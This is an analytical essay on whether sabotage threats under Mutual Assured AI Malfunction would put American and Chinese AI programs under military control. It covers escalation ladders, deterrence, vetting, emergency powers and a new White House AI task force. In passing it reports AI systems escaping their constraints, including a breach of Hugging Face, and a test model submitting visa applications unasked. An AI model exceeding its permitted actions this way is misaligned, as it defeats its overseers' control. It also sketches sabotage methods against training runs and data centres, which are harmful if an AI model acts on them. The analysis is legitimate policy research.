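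The cases also leave out programs that foreign pressure ended. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria apparently never rebuilt it. Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003 after years of sanctions. A study limited to programs that survived would miss both and overstate how likely foreign pressure is to put soldiers in charge.

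## Would threats against AI programs put them under military control?

Governments owned the American, Soviet, Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programs, and soldiers were the obvious users of a bomb. Private companies build the most advanced AI systems in both the United States and China, and most of their customers are civilians. A foreign threat would therefore have to change much more about an AI program to put it under a security institution's control. Nobody has shown that a state has sabotaged a rival's leading AI project, so a forecast has to rely on theory, the nuclear cases and a few recent events that only partly resemble such an attack.

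### What MAIM would threaten

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for such threats, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The only state to have it might invent weapons that cancelled its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Both risks give rivals a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, so a state that bids for dominance should expect them to try.

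Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that starts with spies reading a developer's messages and breaking into its staff's phones. The next step is covert sabotage, in which a planted or blackmailed employee might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks, and finally attacks on many data centres or threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

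"Superintelligence Strategy" names an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors, as the clearest trigger for an attack. The paper argues that attackers should spare data centres that only run consumer services, and suggests that inspections might help states tell these from data centres used for an intelligence recursion.

They use this reasoning to argue against a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, proposed by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. As they describe it, the government would use emergency powers to send AI chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, with the stated goal of a strategic monopoly. They argue that satellites could easily spot the compound, an attacker could destroy it, and China would not wait for the work to finish.

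In this argument, the project is a target because of its declared purpose and visibility. A company that attempted the same thing without soldiers would give Beijing much the same reason to act. But foreign analysts cannot observe a project's purpose directly, and they would probably treat a general in charge as strong evidence of it.

### How threats and military control could feed each other

Suppose a government learns that a rival is preparing to sabotage its leading AI company. The government sends soldiers to guard the company's data centres. The rival concludes that the company now works for the army and prepares more sabotage, so the government sends more soldiers.

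The loop between threats and military control may level off. If the first threat adds one unit of military control, and each added unit provokes enough new threat to add another half unit, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. More generally, if each unit leads to r more units, the total is 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, military control grows until the armed forces control everything. Nobody has measured r for AI programs.

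A government that foresees its rival's reaction may also decide not to put its AI program under military control. Suppose a civilian project has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked and an attack would succeed 60 per cent of the time, so the risk of losing the project is 12 per cent. Military protection cuts the attacker's success rate to 40 per cent, but it also makes the project look like a weapon and raises the chance of an attack to 50 per cent, which increases the risk of loss to 20 per cent. If the chance of an attack would have been 50 per cent anyway, protection lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 20 per cent. The decision therefore depends largely on whether officials believe a civilian project would be left alone.

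Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves gradually, with no single advance as unmistakable as a missile launch. A government that does not know which advance will provoke an attack cannot easily stay safe by stopping short of it. They describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes it difficult for an enemy to judge where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) without firm agreement on red lines.

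AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states in this position have strong incentives to adopt extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage. Their rivals then have worse information and make more mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence. Intelligence services specialise in secrecy, so a government that wants more of it will probably give them a larger role, leaving rivals with even less information.

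Arms inspectors have sometimes solved a similar problem by measuring physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforcing a 1987 treaty used a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to check an AI system for harmful uses in advance.

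In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to avoid hardening their projects and to accept inspection. They argue that a state that hardened its projects anyway would have less to spend on research and would confirm its belligerent intentions, and that its rivals "could then justifiably consider sober next steps".

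This is a good argument that hardening would be unwise, but it does not show that frightened governments would avoid it. It also assumes half of the loop, that rivals would treat protection as grounds for escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. That history is mixed evidence on whether threats lead to military control. Iran accepted inspections in 2015, but after later sabotage it gave the Revolutionary Guards a larger role in guarding the program.

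A company may mistake covert sabotage for a software fault, because training runs often go wrong by themselves, and it would then have no reason to ask for soldiers. But MAIM requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack, so the government would know about the threat even if nobody noticed the sabotage.

### American and Chinese AI on the five steps

Security institutions have taken few of the five steps of control at the leading companies in either country.

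| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Companies protect their own sites; a Pentagon official is building a system for reporting incidents | Companies protect their own sites; the state has wide powers to look for spies |
| Vetting | Companies choose their staff; the government clears people for classified work | Companies choose their staff; officials have restricted some people's travel |
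| Being the main customer | No | No sign of it |
| Directing | No; the government relies on voluntary commitments | Civilian and party bodies set national goals; no sign that the army runs the companies |
| Owning | No | No |

The Pentagon is a small customer for AI companies. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion that March, 200 times the ceiling of its contract. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between AI companies and defence contractors, which put commercial models into military products without making the armed forces the main buyer.

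The case of China is less certain. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time, according to AI Frontiers. Reuters reported in 2025 that the army had requested models from DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, in procurement notices. The government can have the power to demand help without managing a company's daily work, but outsiders cannot see how often officials use that power.

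### Protection that companies cannot provide

An AI company can hire guards and security engineers but may still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it wanted to. In a 2024 report, the American research institute RAND judged that companies could not yet protect their weights from the most capable states and would probably need government help to do so.

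An intelligence agency can help a company while taking almost no control, for example by warning it about an attack and leaving the response to its engineers. If the agency monitors the company's network itself or posts its own people at the data centre, it has taken the first step toward control.

The 2026 war in the Gulf is a partial test of what happens after a physical attack. In early March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a centre in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon protected the centres with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which can stop intruders but not drones.

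TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force said in July it had targeted Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. The Guards have reason to exaggerate, but Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon's centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September.

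Only armed forces could have shot the drones down, and Emirati and Bahraini forces were already responsible for air defence. Emirati officials have since raised the possibility of underground sites and drone defences. Amazon first responded by advising customers to move their work to other regions. It normally designs its services to withstand the loss of one data centre, but losing several in the same area can leave too little capacity. None of these reports describes soldiers taking over the guarding of the buildings or the work inside them.

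The strikes also differed from the attacks that MAIM describes. Iran hit general-purpose computing centres during a wider war, and there is no sign it was trying to stop a particular AI project. A company training a very large model may also find it harder to move its work than a bank that rents a few servers. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that companies are getting better at spreading AI work over several sites, which would make each site a less valuable target and reduce its need for military protection.

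Putting a data centre underground would involve the state much more. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, or four and a half to seven and a half years for a centre that normally takes 18 months. They put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars and add that engineers would struggle to cool the machines or to install many more chips later. A company that has to compete for customers is unlikely to choose this. A government that paid for it would probably want to decide who could use the centre and for what. Building underground could therefore plausibly lead a government from guarding an AI program to directing it.

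### Vetting and travel limits

Some of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe requires an insider, so a government that protects an AI company will soon want to vet the company's staff. The Guards' command in Iran probably gained influence over staff this way.

The number of researchers a company loses to vetting depends on how many people the government vets. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign citizens, and a security service approves 90 per cent of the citizens and 30 per cent of the foreigners. The company keeps 540 citizens and 120 foreigners and loses about a third of its researchers. If the service vets only the 100 people who can copy or alter the model, with the same mix of nationalities, 34 fail, and the company can move them to other work. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large fraction of the staff of an American superintelligence project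 would have to be Chinese nationals. Strict vetting could therefore damage such a project by excluding researchers it needs.

China has already restricted travel by some people in its AI industry. *The Wall Street Journal* reported around the start of March 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them as a bargaining chip. Later that month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that DeepSeek's parent company held their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to the American company Meta.

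These limits came partly from fear of foreign governments, but the fear was of espionage or arrest rather than sabotage. The first report also appeared days before Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal. In the Manus case, officials seem to have worried about losing technology and talent to a foreign buyer. None of this shows that the secret police decide who may work on which model, though it suggests that Beijing would accept some harm to its companies to keep control of their staff.

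### Emergency powers and the dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate scarce materials. A president could use the act to send chips to a military project, but it would not give the army ownership of an AI company.

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that the war did not give him the authority to do so. Congress could still pass a law allowing such a takeover, and judges might defer more to the president after an attack on American soil. China's leaders face fewer obstacles. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency, and Chinese courts are unlikely to block it.

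The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 shows that officials will consider such powers even without a foreign attack. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using its products. He applied the label, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

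The quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about contract terms, so it is not evidence that foreign threats bring military control. It does show that the Pentagon was not directing Anthropic at the time, because it had to threaten the company and still did not get its way. But if officials were ready to discuss compelling the company over a contract, they would probably discuss it again after serious sabotage.

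### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after the president's preferred term for AI. The group reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the civilian heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Two of the four leaders represent security institutions, although Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer, spent most of his career outside them.

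The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies but does not manage them. Its charter directs it to review how companies report breaches and hacks and to recommend better federal responses "under existing authorities", according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at the force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, the leaders commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but, according to a White House account, discussed no new laws or rules.

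Michael's task is the most relevant to the steps of control. He is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). A Pentagon official will therefore learn a good deal about the companies' weaknesses. That knowledge could help the armed forces protect the companies and, later, argue for more control. The task does not let Michael choose a company's managers or decide what its models are for.

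The force's leaders also warned companies that the government would not tolerate late notification or failure to take responsibility. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The reported reasons for creating the task force do not include foreign sabotage. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) gives as background to Clayton's appointment a series of incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints, starting with a breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Clayton stressed competition with China and said that "the risk of not being first is high".

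Fear of a rival's progress, which is a kind of foreign threat, helped bring the Army into the American bomb project in 1942. So far, it has given Washington a reason to leave AI companies alone, because Trump argues that tighter regulation could give Chinese firms an advantage. In June he ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of new models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). The one-page accord that six companies signed in September was also voluntary and left them to police themselves. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the White House presented the accord.

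In November, the Justice Department took a smaller step that had more to do with foreign interference. It set up its own task force to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The FBI, which is part of the department, would probably investigate any sabotage. The announcement mentions no particular attack, and it gives the work to prosecutors without putting the companies under military command.

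On 3 December the government and the companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Anthropic took part in the meeting despite its dispute with the Pentagon. If the companies keep to these dates, their own staff and private auditors will be the first to check their controls.

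### Why the companies may stay in charge

AI companies already have the data centres, money and engineers, whereas Vannevar Bush needed the Army to build factories for the atomic bomb project. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, call this a basic difference between AI and nuclear weapons, whose development governments led. An army that seized a leading AI company would have to rely on the company's existing staff, many of whom could resign.

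The companies would also lose customers. Suppose one of them earns $50 billion a year, 40 per cent of it abroad, and half of its foreign customers refuse to buy from a company under military control. It would lose $10 billion a year, which is fifty times the maximum value of any of the Pentagon contracts of 2025. The government would have to make up the loss or accept a weaker company.

Desch's theory suggests another reason to doubt that threats would put AI programs under military control. If foreign threats usually make soldiers easier for civilian leaders to control, a president could send troops to guard a data centre without letting them run it.

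All of these obstacles could weaken. Private investors might stop paying for ever larger data centres, or AI might become so important in war that a government cared little if the companies lost customers. A government could also leave the companies alone and start a separate military project with models bought from them, much as Iran kept civilian enrichment apart from its weapons research. The companies would then still look civilian, but the most dangerous work would happen in the military project.

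### How far would threats move each step?

Armed forces will want more AI as it becomes more useful to them, so military control could increase after a threat without the threat having caused it. The best evidence would come from comparing similar companies, only some of which had faced sabotage, or from a sudden increase in military control after an attack while the models' abilities stayed the same.

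In both countries, guarding is the step that threats are most likely to affect. Companies cannot shoot down drones and may be unable to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and a government could protect them without disrupting their business. This forecast would look too strong if a government publicly blamed another state for sabotaging a leading AI company and the company then relied on private security alone.

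Threats would probably also increase vetting, mainly of the few hundred people who can copy or alter a company's best models. China has begun to restrict its AI staff for related reasons. Vetting a whole workforce is less likely in the United States because companies would lose talent. An American law that required security clearances for every researcher at a leading company would change that judgement.

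There is little reason to expect sabotage threats to make the armed forces an AI company's main customer. For that to happen, commercial sales would have to shrink or military sales grow enormously, and military purchases depend more on what the models can do in war than on such threats. Even if a leading company did earn most of its income from defence contracts, this would suggest that the threat was responsible only if the contracts followed an attack.

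The military seems unlikely to direct an American company unless there is a war or a very damaging attack. Military direction is somewhat more likely in China, where the government could impose it more easily, although the party's leaders may prefer to give the orders themselves. A Defense Production Act order dictating which models a company must train, or the transfer of a Chinese laboratory to the army's high command, would be strong evidence against this view. The Super Intelligence Force's report on the government's role, due by about mid-February 2027, may show whether American officials are considering anything similar.

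Government ownership of an existing AI company is the least likely step. The state would gain little that it could not get through contracts, secrecy rules and emergency orders, and it might lose the staff who make the company valuable. A new government project under military command is more plausible. If Congress funded one, especially at a hardened site, that would be the clearest warning that the loop had begun, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to attack this kind of project.
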